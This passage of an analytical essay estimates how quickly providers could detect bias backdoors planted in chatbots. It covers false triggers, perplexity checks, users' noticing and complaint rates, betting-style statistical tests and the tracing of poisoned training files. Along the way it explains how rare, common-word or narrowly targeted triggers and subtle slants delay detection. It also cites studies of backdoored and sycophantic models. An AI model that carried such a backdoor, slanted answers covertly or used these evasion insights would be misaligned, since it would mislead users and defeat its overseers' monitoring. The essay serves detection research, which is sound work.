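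A second invented example combines these effects. The trigger frequency is 1 in 10,000, the attack success rate is 0.445, the tester recognises half the biased answers, and the reporting rate is 1 in 10,000. The provider now needs about 135,000 random tests, four times as many as in the table. Complaints fall twentyfold, to one every three weeks.

### False triggers make a backdoor more common

The calculation so far includes only the trigger the attacker planted. Other inputs may also set off the backdoor, and these false triggers raise the rate at which ordinary users encounter the behaviour. If a false trigger appears in a share *g* of conversations and sets off the backdoor in a share *q* of those, it adds roughly *gq* to *fs*.

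Yang and colleagues showed in 2021 how large this addition can be. They planted a backdoor in BERT, a small language model they had trained to label film reviews as positive or negative. The trigger was a whole sentence about watching the film with friends at a nearby cinema last weekend. When they inserted it into reviews, the model gave 96% of them the attacker's chosen label.

They then inserted fragments of the sentence. "I have watched this movie with my friends" worked on 94% of reviews, and "I have watched this movie last weekend" on 93%. A version that mentioned only the nearby cinema worked on 40%. A clean model gave the same wrong verdict on about 6% of reviews, whichever fragment was inserted, so ordinary mistakes explain very little of the effect.

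People often write sentences like these in film reviews. Suppose the full sentence appears in 1 in 10 million reviews and the fragment about friends in 1 in 10,000. The fragment makes the behaviour about a thousand times more common, which moves the backdoor from the bottom row of the table to the row for 1 in 10,000. The number of random tests needed falls from over 30 million to about 32,000.

The team repeated the experiment with other kinds of text. Fragments worked on 55% of product reviews on average, and on 88% and 99% of comments in two collections used to train models to detect abuse. In both collections, the phrase "Here are my thoughts" alone set off the backdoor 99% of the time.

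Yavuz and Gursoy (2024), in *Injecting Bias into Text Classification Models using Backdoor Attacks*, found that synonyms of the trigger can also work. They trained film-review classifiers to label a review negative if it called a man a "strong actor". With a tenth of the training data poisoned, BERT did the same for "great actor" and "magnetic actor", which they had not planted. Other versions were much narrower. A BERT model trained with "vigorous actor" as the trigger, and half as much poisoned data, never responded to "robust actor". Paraphrasing the whole review usually disabled the backdoor in BERT. In the main tests, the backdoor worked on at most 24% of paraphrased reviews. Nearly all the success rates on unparaphrased reviews are multiples of 1/33, which suggests that the test used only 33 reviews, so small differences between the rates mean little.

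### Do language models respond to false triggers too?

BERT only classifies text, and a chatbot might learn a trigger more precisely. The newer evidence is mixed. In *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026), a team at Microsoft trained chat models to produce a fixed hateful sentence when the input contained the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars. This trigger is five tokens long in these models, and the team tested random selections of those tokens.

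The smallest model, with 270 million parameters, responded to a single one of the trigger's tokens about half the time. In one version, a vertical bar alone was enough. Vertical bars are common in computer code and plain-text tables, so programmers would soon have discovered this backdoor. Llama-3.1-8B responded often when the prompt contained three or more of the tokens, while Phi-4-mini was less sensitive. Bullwinkel and colleagues found no clear relationship between a model's sensitivity and its size or fine-tuning method.

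The order of the words may also matter. *BadEngram* (2026) describes a backdoor in a component that some language models use to look up stored information. The full trigger worked 96.6% of the time and its first five tokens 79.8% of the time, but the same tokens in reverse or shuffled order worked about 0.1% of the time. This component recognises sequences of tokens, so other backdoors may be less sensitive to order. If they are similarly sensitive, users will set off a backdoor by accident only when they write part of the trigger in its original order.

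Some backdoors are less likely to activate on text that only resembles the trigger. When Souly and colleagues tested their language-switching backdoor with a trigger that looked similar to the planted one, the models generally continued in English. They found the same precision in a backdoor that made a fine-tuned model comply with harmful requests. However, testing one similar trigger is limited evidence, because users write far more varied text.

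The most useful measurement for a provider is the share of ordinary requests that activate a backdoor by accident, because it can be used directly in the formulas. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) reports this share for models with a backdoor that leaks users' information, based on 5,000 general requests to each model. Between 0.8% and 1.2% of the requests activated the backdoor when the trigger was one word, and about 0.1% did when it was four or five words. Some of the requests may have contained the one-word trigger.

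A backdoor that fired by accident on 0.1% of requests would be exposed quickly, however rare its planted trigger was. About 3,000 random tests would give the provider a 95% chance of seeing it, and the invented chatbot would receive ten complaints a day. But the 0.1% figure rests on only five requests out of 5,000, so the true rate could be considerably lower. Leaked data is also easier to recognise than a slanted opinion.

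### Triggers that spread to related names

For a bias backdoor, the most relevant false triggers are probably related names. Hughes and colleagues tied a backdoor to Joe Biden, and it also responded to Donald Trump and Barack Obama. The poisoned examples referred to Biden only by phrases such as "President Biden" and "POTUS Joe". The team tested the plain name "Joe Biden", which never appeared in those examples, to see whether the model had learned the idea and not just the wording. They concluded that the model had extended the trigger to prominent US politicians in general.

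The success rate of up to 97% with these names probably overstates how much the backdoor contributed. In the team's tests of whether Llama-3.1-8B would comply with harmful requests, the median random string had a success rate of 53%. Many inputs weakened the model's refusals, including ones unrelated to politics.

It is also uncertain whether a slant would spread in the same way as a failure to refuse. The experiment with the chatbot hostile to Elon Musk cannot show whether it would, because the grader ignored hostility towards anyone else.

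If a slant does spread to other names, the spread helps users a little and testers more. If the names of Biden, Trump and Obama each appear in 1 in 1,000 conversations, a backdoor that responds to all three would produce about three times as many complaints as one that responds only to Biden. A tester with a list of names would find the backdoor if the list included any of the three, although she might then misidentify the attacker's intended target.

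### Rare words stand out

An attacker can prevent most accidental activations of the backdoor by choosing a trigger word that hardly anyone uses. But an automatic check for improbable words can catch such a trigger, even if the provider doesn't know in advance what it is.

One method uses perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is. A program deletes each word of a message in turn and uses a separate language model to calculate the perplexity of what remains. The perplexity falls sharply when the program deletes a meaningless string from the middle of a sentence, whereas deleting an ordinary word usually leaves it about the same or raises it.

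Yang and colleagues flagged the 10% of words whose removal left the text with the lowest perplexity. This caught rare-word triggers in 98% to almost 100% of film, product and business reviews. It caught ordinary sentences used as triggers in at most about 1% of texts, because each word in such a sentence fits its neighbours.

In the comments used for abuse detection, the check caught only about 70% of the rare words. These comments already contained unusual swear words, so the trigger stood out less. The check would probably have a similar problem with a chatbot, since users paste in code, misspell words and switch between languages.

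The check also flags a tenth of the words in every clean message, so a flagged word is not evidence of an attack. The provider would have to delete many harmless words to remove a few triggers. If the trigger appears in 1 in 10 million conversations, the invented chatbot would receive it about once a day, among millions of messages that also contain flagged words. The check could stop the trigger from working without anyone learning that the model had a backdoor.

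Attackers once had another reason to choose rare words: common ones did not always work. In an experiment with film reviews, Yavuz and Gursoy replaced "strong" with three synonyms of different frequencies and poisoned 5% of the training data each time. The table gives the results for a simple statistical classifier and for BERT.

| Trigger word before "actor" | Occurrences of the word in the reviews | Success in the simple classifier | Success in BERT |
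| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| strong | 1,681 | 33% | 100% |
| powerful | 980 | 42% | 100% |
| capable | 433 | 91% | 100% |
| vigorous | 18 | 100% | 100% |

The simple classifier was probably less affected by the common words because it had seen them in many genuine reviews, which weakened the planted association. BERT learned all four equally well. If larger models behave like BERT, a provider that searches only for odd words will miss backdoors triggered by common ones.

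### Reach and exposure

A common trigger reaches more people each day, but it also exposes the backdoor sooner. In the simple model these two effects cancel exactly. If one in 1,000 biased answers leads to a complaint, the model will give about 1,000 biased answers, on average, before the first complaint, however common the trigger is. That first complaint takes just over a day on average with a trigger frequency of 1 in 10,000, and three years with a frequency of 1 in 10 million.

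With random testing too, the average number of biased answers users see before a test finds one doesn't depend on the trigger's frequency. If the provider runs 10,000 tests a day and recognises every biased answer, that number is also about 1,000.

Making the bias subtler, unlike making the trigger rarer, increases the number of people affected before the backdoor is found. If only one in 10,000 biased answers leads to a complaint, the model will give an average of 10,000 biased answers before the first complaint. If the provider waits for ten complaints before it investigates, that number rises to about 100,000.

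Attackers can also make accidental activations rarer. Yang and colleagues built backdoors that responded to fragments of the trigger only 4% to 10% of the time on average, compared with 55% to 99% for backdoors with ordinary sentence triggers. The rate for film reviews was 8%, close to the clean model's error rate of about 6%. The perplexity check detected these triggers in fewer than 7% of texts. Accidental activations may therefore expose a backdoor, but a provider cannot rely on them.

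An attacker who wants to spread a slant needs a trigger that appears in the conversations of the people she wants to influence. This limits how rare the trigger can be, and a secret phrase would be useless. But if her audience is small, a trigger that is very rare overall may still reach all of it.

Suppose the target is a candidate in a local election, and 200 voters ask the invented chatbot about her in the month before the vote. The chatbot has 300 million conversations that month, so the trigger frequency is about 1 in 1.5 million. About 180 of the voters get a biased answer. With one complaint per 1,000 biased answers, there is an 84% chance that none of them complains before the election. The provider would need about 5 million random tests to be 95% sure of seeing the bias, while a tester who thought to ask about this candidate would probably see it in the first answer.

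## Do users notice biased answers and report them?

The examples above used guessed complaint rates of one per 1,000 biased answers, or one per 10,000 if the slant is subtle. Records of user feedback and experiments with slanted chatbots give some idea of how realistic these rates are.

A user reports a biased answer only if they notice the bias, blame the model for it, find a way to report it, and bother to do so. The reporting rate is the product of the rates at each step. If 20% of users notice the bias, half of those blame the model, and 1% of those report it, the reporting rate is 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.01, or one in 1,000.

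### One answer, with nothing to compare it to

Users don't see the answer a clean model would have given. Someone who asks a chatbot poisoned against Tesla's owner about the company's factories reads about the owner's broken promises, and every sentence may be true. The bias is in the tone and the selection of facts. To detect it, the user would need to compare the answer with one from a clean model or one about a comparable person.

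In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) had people discuss a city budget with a conservative, liberal or neutral chatbot. The two slanted chatbots used much the same persuasion techniques as the neutral one but stressed different considerations. The conservative chatbot wrote about citizens' safety and veterans' sacrifices, and the liberal one about education and support for vulnerable people. Either answer would look like ordinary advice to someone who saw only that one. The researchers could see the difference because they could compare conversations with all three chatbots.

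Users can recognize gibberish, or a rant about South Africa in reply to a question about baseball, without seeing a second answer, and they do report faults like these. In 2022 Meta opened its research chatbot BlenderBot 3 to the public and asked people who clicked thumbs-down to choose a reason. *BlenderBot 3* (2022) reports that users of the larger version marked 1.15% of its turns as off-topic and 1.10% as nonsensical or incorrect, but only 0.16% as rude and 0.12% as resembling spam or advertising. These rates also depend on how often the chatbot made each mistake, so they don't prove that users overlook the subtler ones. But the menu had no option for bias, so a user who noticed a slant would have had to choose "rude" or "other".

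Researchers who study biased image generators often give participants a second set of images for comparison. In *Can we Debias Social Stereotypes in AI-Generated Images?* (2025), participants saw two sets of images for each of nine queries, one from the original query and one from a refined version. An ordinary user sees only the first set. Bias is still easier to notice in a set of images than in a paragraph of text, because a user who asks for surgeons and gets ten men can see the pattern immediately.

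### What people notice in experiments

Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) ran the earliest large experiment, reported in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*. They asked 1,506 people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Two thirds of them wrote with an assistant that suggested sentences as they typed and had a hidden instruction to argue either for or against social media. These participants then rated whether the assistant's suggestions were "reasonable and balanced".

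Fisher and colleagues let people talk freely with the chatbot, which is closer to normal use. Their 299 participants, all Democrats or Republicans, discussed obscure political topics as well as the budget. About 81% began a topic by asking what it was, and only about 6% asked for the model's opinion. People who ask a neutral question have little reason to expect a partisan answer.

The closest evidence on backdoors that favour a product comes from *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026). In two experiments, 2,012 regular readers of e-books each chose a book to keep, using either a search engine or a chatbot running on a recent model such as GPT-5.2 or Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers had randomly chosen a fifth of the books to be "sponsored". Some participants used a chatbot instructed to steer them towards these books, and others used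 one that was also instructed to hide the steering.

| Experiment | Participants who noticed the slant | Effect of the slant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Jakesch and colleagues | 10% if the assistant shared their opinion, 30% if it didn't | 45% called social media good for society after using the favourable assistant, compared with 35% who had no assistant |
| Fisher and colleagues | 54% | Democrats who used the conservative chatbot cut education funding by 5.7% on average |
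| Salvi and colleagues, open steering | 22% | 61% chose a sponsored book, compared with 22% who used the search engine |
| Salvi and colleagues, hidden steering | 15% | 41% chose a sponsored book |

The 54% is close to what guessing would produce. Participants chose between saying the model was biased and saying it was not, so random guesses would have been right about half the time. The analysis also left out how many users of the neutral chatbot wrongly suspected it of bias.

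The 15% may also overstate how many users noticed the steering. Salvi and colleagues' figures imply that roughly 10% to 12% of participants reported bias even when the software only listed the sponsored books first. Hiding the steering reduced suspicion almost to that level.

All three teams asked participants directly about bias or balance. Nobody asks ordinary users that, so fewer of them would probably notice. But each participant had only a single short session, and someone who discusses the same subject with a chatbot every week has more chances to see a pattern.

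People are better at recognising open disagreement. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026), most participants correctly reported whether a chatbot had agreed or disagreed with them. They were less accurate when it disagreed, possibly because its respectful tone softened the disagreement. Users might overlook polite criticism produced by a backdoor for the same reason.

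Users whose opinions have been changed by a biased answer may also see no reason to complain. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), an experiment with 83 people, 59% of those who talked to a chatbot that always opposed them changed their opinion, compared with 31% of those who talked to a balanced one. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), 53 people discussed moral scenarios with one chatbot that tried to shift their judgements and another that did not. Their judgements were still shifted two weeks later, but they had not realised that the first chatbot was trying to persuade them and found the two chatbots equally likable and convincing.

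People who notice that an answer is biased may still be influenced by it. Fisher and colleagues found no evidence that participants who recognised the bias were less influenced by it, though they warn that the experiment may have been too small to detect a difference.

### When users like the slant

Participants in Jakesch and colleagues' experiment were three times as likely to notice the slant when it went against their own opinion. If users of the chatbot that is hostile to Musk react similarly, most complaints will come from his admirers, while his critics may click thumbs-up. A provider could easily dismiss the complaints as partisan.

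Some slanted answers get better ratings than neutral ones. Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *GenAI Advertising*, built a chatbot that worked product advertisements into its replies and tested it with 179 people. Participants who saw unlabelled advertisements found the replies more credible and helpful than those who saw none.

Research on sycophancy shows the same problem when answers are slanted towards the user. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), participants rated an objective assistant 3.66 for respect on average and the most flattering version 4.47. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), 7% of people who had used a sycophantic model described it as objective or unbiased in their written comments, about the same as the 8% who did so for a model that was not sycophantic.

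Some users notice when a chatbot flatters them, and some of those users welcome it. *I had nobody to turn to* (2026) reports LGBTQ+ users' views on chatbots as a source of personal advice. One user called them "pandering" and another described a "yes man". Others valued the constant agreement, often because they had few people to support them. A bias backdoor that praised a group its users belonged to could get a similarly mixed reception.

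### From noticing to complaining

A user who notices something odd may not blame the model or realize there are grounds to complain. Participants in Tang and colleagues' experiment generally noticed that the chatbot mentioned products, but did not necessarily see this as advertising. Even when the chatbot displayed a disclosure, 49% noticed no advertisements. Once participants learned what the chatbot had been doing, they called it manipulative and intrusive.

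Trust in the model makes this step harder. When the writing assistant contradicted participants' opinions, only 15% of them thought it lacked knowledge or expertise. A reader who thinks a chatbot is knowledgeable may believe its harsh answer about a businessman rather than suspect the model is biased. None of these experiments measured how often people blame the model, so this step is the least certain part of the calculation.

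The evidence on how many people use the feedback buttons is much better. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) examined nine weeks of records from 372 developers who used a coding assistant inside Google. The developers rated 0.6% of its answers, and 2% of their conversations included a rating. According to *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools* (2026), users of Asta, an AI tool for scientific research, gave feedback on fewer than 2% of its reports.

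BlenderBot 3 got much more feedback. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (2023) reports that, in the conversations users agreed to share, 31% of users rated at least one message, and users gave a thumbs-down to 2.2% of all the chatbot's messages. People trying out a research chatbot may be more willing to rate it than people trying to get work done.

These rates cover all answers, good and bad, but the Google records also allow a rough estimate of how often unhappy users click a button. Nam and colleagues used a language model to judge the mood of the developers' messages, and it rated about 2,500 of roughly 36,000 messages (7%) as displeased with the previous answer. The developers clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down about 200 times, but only 32 of those clicks went with a message that sounded pleased or displeased. Even if all 32 were thumbs-downs from displeased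 developers, only about one displeased message in 80 would have come with a click.

The developers had already told the assistant what was wrong, and many users of other chatbots do the same. Several of Tang and colleagues' participants questioned the chatbot about its advertisements, but very few clicked on the disclosure. A provider that searches its conversations for such remarks will find far more complaints than the buttons collect, though the number depends heavily on how it searches. *WildFeedback* (2024) found signs of satisfaction or dissatisfaction in about 13% of WildChat conversations with more than one exchange. *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (2024) found feedback in 485 of the first 1,000 such conversations.

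Such a search can still miss complaints about bias. *WildFeedback* looks for dissatisfaction with problems such as factual errors, insufficient detail and poor style, but not slanted content. A complaint like "that's unfair to him" might end up in a general category of negative feedback, along with complaints about code that did not run.

Other dissatisfied users just leave. *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026), a study of students' conversations with ChatGPT, found that expressing frustration was among the strongest signs that a student would stop using it. At Google, developers who sent more negative messages were also less likely to return, but the correlation was weak (0.15).

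Users who give feedback are not representative of all users. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which analyses ratings of Claude's answers, warns that users may be more likely to rate conversations that went very well or very badly. A mildly slanted paragraph is unlikely to make a conversation seem very good or very bad, so users may be less likely to rate it.

Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024), in *Constraining Participation*, surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023. They mainly sought people who had given feedback, so the survey can't measure how common feedback is. Daily users were more likely to click the thumbs buttons, and people who had used AI tools before ChatGPT were more likely to write comments. Among the 152 who had written comments, a social or ethical concern about an answer was the least common of the listed motives. Most wanted to improve the system or report a technical problem. Of the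 78 respondents who had never given feedback, 35% didn't know they could.

Combining these figures gives a very rough reporting rate. Suppose 15% of users notice the slant, as with Salvi and colleagues' hidden steering, half of them blame the model, and one in 80 of those clicks thumbs-down. The provider then gets one thumbs-down for about every 1,100 biased answers. If a third of thumbs-downs include a written explanation, it gets one written complaint for about every 3,300. The guess of one in 1,000 therefore looks reasonable for clicks but too high for complaints that explain the problem. The figures come from different products and kinds of users, so the true rate could easily be several times higher or lower.

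### Experts and the people the model targets

An average reporting rate hides large differences between users. Some can recognise a slant without seeing a second answer. A local candidate's campaign staff, for example, know her record, so they can see what a chatbot has left out. In the earlier election example, 200 voters asked about her, and the chance that any of them would complain was only 16%. Suppose ten of her staff also ask. About nine get a biased answer, and if each of those nine has a one in three chance of complaining, the chance that at least one of them does is 97%.

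That one-in-three chance is another guess, because nobody seems to have measured how often the targets of a slant notice it. Evidence from other kinds of algorithms suggests that personal knowledge helps. Dai and colleagues describe research by Shen and colleagues (2021) on "everyday algorithm auditing", in which ordinary people find faults by drawing on their cultural background or their knowledge of a particular setting. Dai and colleagues also propose that reporting systems should accept complaints from anyone a model affects, including people who don't use it. Someone could then file a report after hearing from a friend that a chatbot has been disparaging her.

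Experts do not always complain about biased answers. The developers at Google were professionals using their own employer's tool, yet they rated very few of its answers. Some targets will also mistakenly call an accurate but unflattering answer biased.

But a provider can check a complaint with a few questions once it knows which subject to ask about. People who notice a slant are often right about its direction. Among Salvi and colleagues' participants who reported bias, about 80% of the books they named as promoted were sponsored, or 68% when the chatbot hid its intent. The backdoor that targeted Joe Biden made 44.5% of answers about him negative, so a provider that asked six questions about him would have a 97% chance of seeing at least one negative answer.

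The most useful complaint includes the exact question, the full answer, and the model's answer to the same question about a comparable person. A journalist or researcher who suspects a slant can assemble this in an afternoon and publish it. Ordinary feedback buttons don't ask for a comparison. Cooper and Zafiroglu also found that only 11% of people who had written comments to OpenAI recalled any follow-up. The provider may never look at a good complaint sent through a feedback button. If users of the invented chatbot rated 2% of their conversations, as Google's developers did, the complaint would be among about 200,000 rated conversations that day.

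## Can many complaints added together reveal a backdoor?

A single complaint that a chatbot was unfair to someone is weak evidence of a backdoor, and a large provider gets too many complaints to investigate each by hand. But counting complaints by subject with a program might show that one subject attracts more of them than its popularity explains.

*From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) presents a statistical test for this kind of excess, designed to find groups of people whom a system harms unusually often, such as loan applicants of a particular race and age. The paper does not apply the test to backdoors, but the same method can be used for them if the groups are topics of conversation.

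### How the test works

The test compares a group's share of the complaints with its share of the system's users. If young men receive a tenth of all vaccine doses but account for three tenths of the reports of a side effect, the ratio is 3. The analyst chooses a factor, *β*, and uses the test to judge whether the ratio really exceeds *β* or only appears to by chance.

Setting *β* above 1 allows for groups that complain more readily than others. If a group's ratio exceeds 1.75 and it reports bad experiences at most 1.25 times as readily as the average user, it must have them at least 1.75 / 1.25 = 1.4 times as often as average.

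Complaints arrive one at a time, and the test updates its evidence after each. The version that Dai and colleagues found the best compromise between speed and reliability works like a series of bets. Imagine a gambler who starts with $1. Before each complaint arrives, he bets a little of his money that it will come from the group, at odds that would be fair if the group's ratio were exactly *β*. If the true ratio is *β* or less, he can expect to break even at best. If it is higher and he bets sensibly, his fortune tends to grow, so its size measures the evidence against the group's ratio being *β* or less. The test tracks the natural logarithm of this fortune, which starts at 0:

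new evidence = old evidence + ln(1 + *λ*(*x* − *βp*))

Here *p* is the group's share of use, and *x* is 1 if the complaint comes from the group and 0 otherwise. The size of the bet, *λ*, is between 0 and 1. It starts at 0, and the program adjusts it after each complaint, using only the complaints received so far.

Every group has its own score, and the analyst raises an alarm when one of them passes

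ln(number of groups / *α*)

where *α* is the risk of a false alarm that she will accept. With 29 groups and *α* = 0.1, the threshold is ln 290, or about 5.7, which means the gambler has turned his $1 into $290.

She can check the scores after every complaint. An ordinary significance test is designed for a single look, and repeating it daily on new data would sooner or later produce a false alarm, because each repeat adds another chance of one. But if the odds are fair or against the gambler, the chance that his fortune ever reaches 290 times its starting value is at most 1 in 290, however long he plays (this is Ville's inequality). Across 29 groups, the total risk of a false alarm is therefore at most 29/290, or 10%.

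### Sixty-one reports of myocarditis

Dai and colleagues tried the test on VAERS, the US government's database of reported vaccine side effects. COVID-19 vaccines raised the risk of myocarditis, inflammation of the heart muscle, among young men, but researchers confirmed who was most affected only by analysing the reports afterwards. The team replayed the reports in the order they had arrived, divided people into 29 groups by sex and age, and estimated each group's share of vaccinations from government figures.

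With *β* = 2, the betting-style test flagged men aged 18–29 after 61 reports, on 23 March 2021, and boys aged 12–17 after 241 reports, on 8 May. Raising *β* to 3 delayed the first alarm only to the 80th report. The order of the reports made some difference. When the team shuffled them 100 times, the test flagged a group within 100 reports in about 80 of the shuffles.

Sixty-one is a small number, but the analysts already knew which complaint to look for, and kept only reports about COVID-19 vaccines that mentioned myocarditis. They suggest that doctors' published case studies could have alerted the people running the database to the problem. A provider looking for an unknown backdoor would have no such hint about its target or the kind of complaint to look for.

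### The test on an imaginary chatbot

These numbers are illustrative and don't come from the paper. Suppose the invented chatbot, with its 10 million conversations a day, receives 5,000 complaints a day about all kinds of faults. The provider sorts conversations into 10,000 topics. One of those topics is the trigger, and it comes up in 1 in 10,000 conversations.

At the average complaint rate, this topic would get 0.5 complaints a day. The backdoor adds the 0.9 a day calculated earlier, for a total of 1.4. The topic's share of complaints is then 2.8 times its share of use.

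With *β* = 2, the best size for the bet is 0.4. Each complaint about the topic then adds 0.336 to the score, and each complaint about anything else subtracts 0.00008. In 10,000 complaints, about 2.8 concern the topic and add 0.94 in total, while the rest subtract 0.80, so the score rises by about 0.14. The threshold for 10,000 topics and *α* = 0.1 is ln 100,000, or 11.5, and reaching it takes about 810,000 complaints, or 162 days.

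Setting *β* to 1 cuts the wait to about 122,000 complaints, or 24 days. By then the provider has received about 34 complaints about the topic, when 12 would be normal. But with *β* = 1 the test would also flag many harmless topics, because some topics cause more dissatisfaction than others. A provider could reduce these false alarms by comparing each topic with its own past share of complaints, but this comparison would reveal a backdoor only if the backdoor arrived with a new version of the model.

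The table shows how changing one assumption at a time affects the wait. The last row shows the wait if a program first picks out complaints about unfairness, keeping all the complaints the backdoor causes but only a tenth of the others.

| Assumption | Share of complaints divided by share of use | Wait with *β* = 2 | Wait with *β* = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original example | 2.8 | 162 days | 24 days |
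| Topic comes up in 1 in 100,000 conversations | 2.8 | 4.4 years | 8 months |
| One complaint per 10,000 biased answers instead of per 1,000 | 1.2 | No alarm expected | 4 years |
| Provider counts only complaints about unfairness | 19 | 21 days | 19 days |

All these waits assume that the program makes the best bet from the first complaint. A program that has to learn the right bet will take longer, and the paper's proof allows a wait more than twice as long in the worst case.

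A topic that is ten times rarer takes ten times as long to flag, just as it takes ten times as many random tests to find. A subtler slant hurts this method more than it hurts simple complaint counts, because the few extra complaints are hard to distinguish from the ordinary ones. Sorting the complaints first helps a great deal, and serves the same purpose as the myocarditis filter. Sorting requires a program that recognises complaints about bias, which existing tools for finding dissatisfied users were not built to do.

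The wait grows slowly with the number of topics, because the threshold depends on the logarithm of that number. If the provider already suspected one topic and tested only that, the original example would take 32 days instead of 162. Increasing the number of topics from 10,000 to a million would lengthen the wait by only 40%, so a provider could feasibly use a separate label for every person and company in a large encyclopedia.

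### What the counts can miss

The test can only flag a topic that has a label. A question about Tesla's factories can activate the backdoor against Elon Musk, but a sorting program may label it "manufacturing". If the program puts all conversations about Musk under a broad label such as "business leaders", which covers 1 in 100 conversations, the backdoor's 0.9 extra complaints a day are added to about 50 ordinary ones. The ratio for that label is 1.02, too low for any sensible *β* to flag. A trigger that is a writing style or a meaningless phrase may not match any label. Dai and colleagues hope for methods that form groups as reports come in, but their own test needs a list of groups in advance.

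A high ratio can also come from users who complain more readily than others. If a celebrity's fans are three times as likely to report criticism of him as other users are to report their own bad experiences, his name can have a ratio of 3 even if the chatbot treats him fairly.

The team studied unequal reporting using 2019 mortgage application data from three large US lenders. They looked for groups whose members were often refused loans despite healthy finances, and simulated who would complain. With *β* = 1.6, the betting-style test needed an average of 4,157 reports to raise an alarm when financially healthy applicants were the most likely to complain, and the first group it flagged had 1.82 times the average rate of such refusals. When applicants in financial trouble were the most likely to complain, the alarm came sooner, after 1,688 reports, but was somewhat less accurate, as the flagged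 group's rate was 1.71 times the average. The choice of *β* mattered more than who complained. When healthy applicants were the most likely to complain, raising *β* from 1.2 to 1.8 increased the average wait from 638 reports to more than 16,000.

People can also organise false complaints, as they already do with bad reviews of films and shops. In the illustration, each complaint can at most double the gambler's money, so turning $1 into $100,000 takes at least 17 winning bets. The first complaint earns nothing because the bet starts at 0, so 18 people complaining about the same politician on the first day could set off the alarm. A false alarm would do little harm if the provider treated it as a reason to test the model rather than as proof of a backdoor.

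Privacy rules may keep the provider from learning how often each topic comes up. The provider needs only a sample of conversations, but a large one. If a topic appears in 1 in 10,000 conversations, estimating its share to within about 10% would require labeling about a million conversations. Anthropic's Clio, which sorts batches of Claude conversations into clusters and has Claude label the clusters, could supply such figures for the larger topics. If business customers forbid the provider to read their conversations, the sample will omit their use, and complaints from their users will make some topics look worse than they are.

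### Who would collect the complaints?

In a 2026 follow-up, Dai and colleagues propose that organisations build permanent systems for *aggregated individual reporting*. The organisation running such a system would combine people's reports of specific experiences over time to describe how an AI system behaves, and would act when the reports revealed certain patterns. Dai and colleagues know of no public system of this kind for AI in mainstream use.

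Two US government databases show why the second step matters. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau passes each complaint about a bank to that bank, which has to respond. Academics have found troubling patterns in these complaints, but as far as the team knows, the patterns have never led to enforcement or new laws. VAERS staff, by contrast, look for side effects that appear unusually often after a particular vaccine, and have discovered several that way. A provider that answered each complaint about a slanted reply with an apology, as in the first system, could satisfy every user without noticing that they were all asking about the same person.

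The provider is best placed to run the test, since it knows how often each topic comes up and can question the model immediately. But it can also ignore the result or keep it private. An outside organisation could publish its findings, but it would not have the usage figures, so it could not tell whether a topic draws many complaints because the model handles it badly or because many people ask about it. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026), which proposes similar monitoring, also says that it needs better data on exposure, meaning how many people use a system and for what. Funding is also a problem for outsiders. Dai and colleagues point to UberCheats, a browser extension for checking drivers' pay, which no longer exists.

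Outsiders can at least gather complaints that people have already posted publicly. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) describes a program that sorts social media posts about AI by type of harm and finds surges after particular product releases. How long it takes to detect a harm depends mostly on how long people wait before they post, and they might never post about a backdoor that targets a little-known person.

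According to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026), legal duties to report AI incidents in May 2026 were narrow, varied by jurisdiction, and did not cover most of the world's AI systems. Reports under EU law go to several different bodies, none of which has to combine or publish them. The EU's definition of a "serious incident" also leaves out many harms that most people would call serious, and it would probably not cover a chatbot's unfair paragraph about a businessman.

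*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) argues for reporting systems partly because regulators would not have to specify in advance which harms to look for. Such systems would be well suited to finding backdoors, but only if somebody combined the reports. A provider that sends regulators its worst incidents one by one has no reason to include hundreds of mild complaints that matter only as a group.

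### From a complaint to its cause

The provider's next step is to reproduce the reported behavior, whether it appears in one complaint or a cluster. An engineer repeats the user's question many times under the original conditions, including the system prompt and any web pages the model had retrieved.

She then asks the same questions about someone comparable. Suppose 9 of 20 answers about the first person are hostile, and 1 of 20 about the second. If the model were equally likely to be hostile about both people, a gap this large would appear less than 1% of the time. Comparing the first person with a second or third comparable person is worthwhile because a backdoor's effect can spread to related names.

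A reported conversation is also more useful than a random test because, if a backdoor caused the answer, the conversation contains the trigger. The engineer can delete or replace one part at a time and see which change makes the hostility disappear. This gives her a candidate trigger without having to search through millions of possible words.

None of this shows where the behaviour came from. For that she has to look in the training data, and Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Beware What You Autocomplete*, built a tool that starts from a single complaint. Their CodeTracer is for models that complete computer code. It assumes that a user has reported an insecure completion and that the provider still has the fine-tuning data. It works in three stages:

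1. A language model (GPT-4.1 in the main tests) reads the reported code and writes a structured description of the fault, leaving out superficial details such as variable names.
2. A second program compares the insecure snippet with every function in the fine-tuning data and keeps the 500 most similar files.
3. The language model reads each of the 500 files and decides whether it contains the same fault.

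The team tested CodeTracer on models fine-tuned on 80,000 ordinary Python files and, for most attacks, 20 poisoned ones. They used eight known attacks and three kinds of insecure code, one of which switches off the check that a program is talking to the right server. CodeTracer missed at most 3% of the poisoned files, while ten other methods missed between 17% and all of them. After the team removed the files CodeTracer had flagged, the backdoors worked at most 3% of the time. A search took about 47 seconds and cost $0.33. CodeTracer still found the poisoned files when they were mixed with 8 million clean ones.

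CodeTracer also named between 25 and 72 clean files in each test. The paper rounds this false positive rate to zero, since there were 80,000 clean files. But when only 20 files are poisoned, more than half of the files it names are clean. An engineer could still read through 50 or 100 files in a day. Deleting a few dozen clean files from 80,000 would do little harm, but the list would be poor evidence against the people who wrote the files on it.

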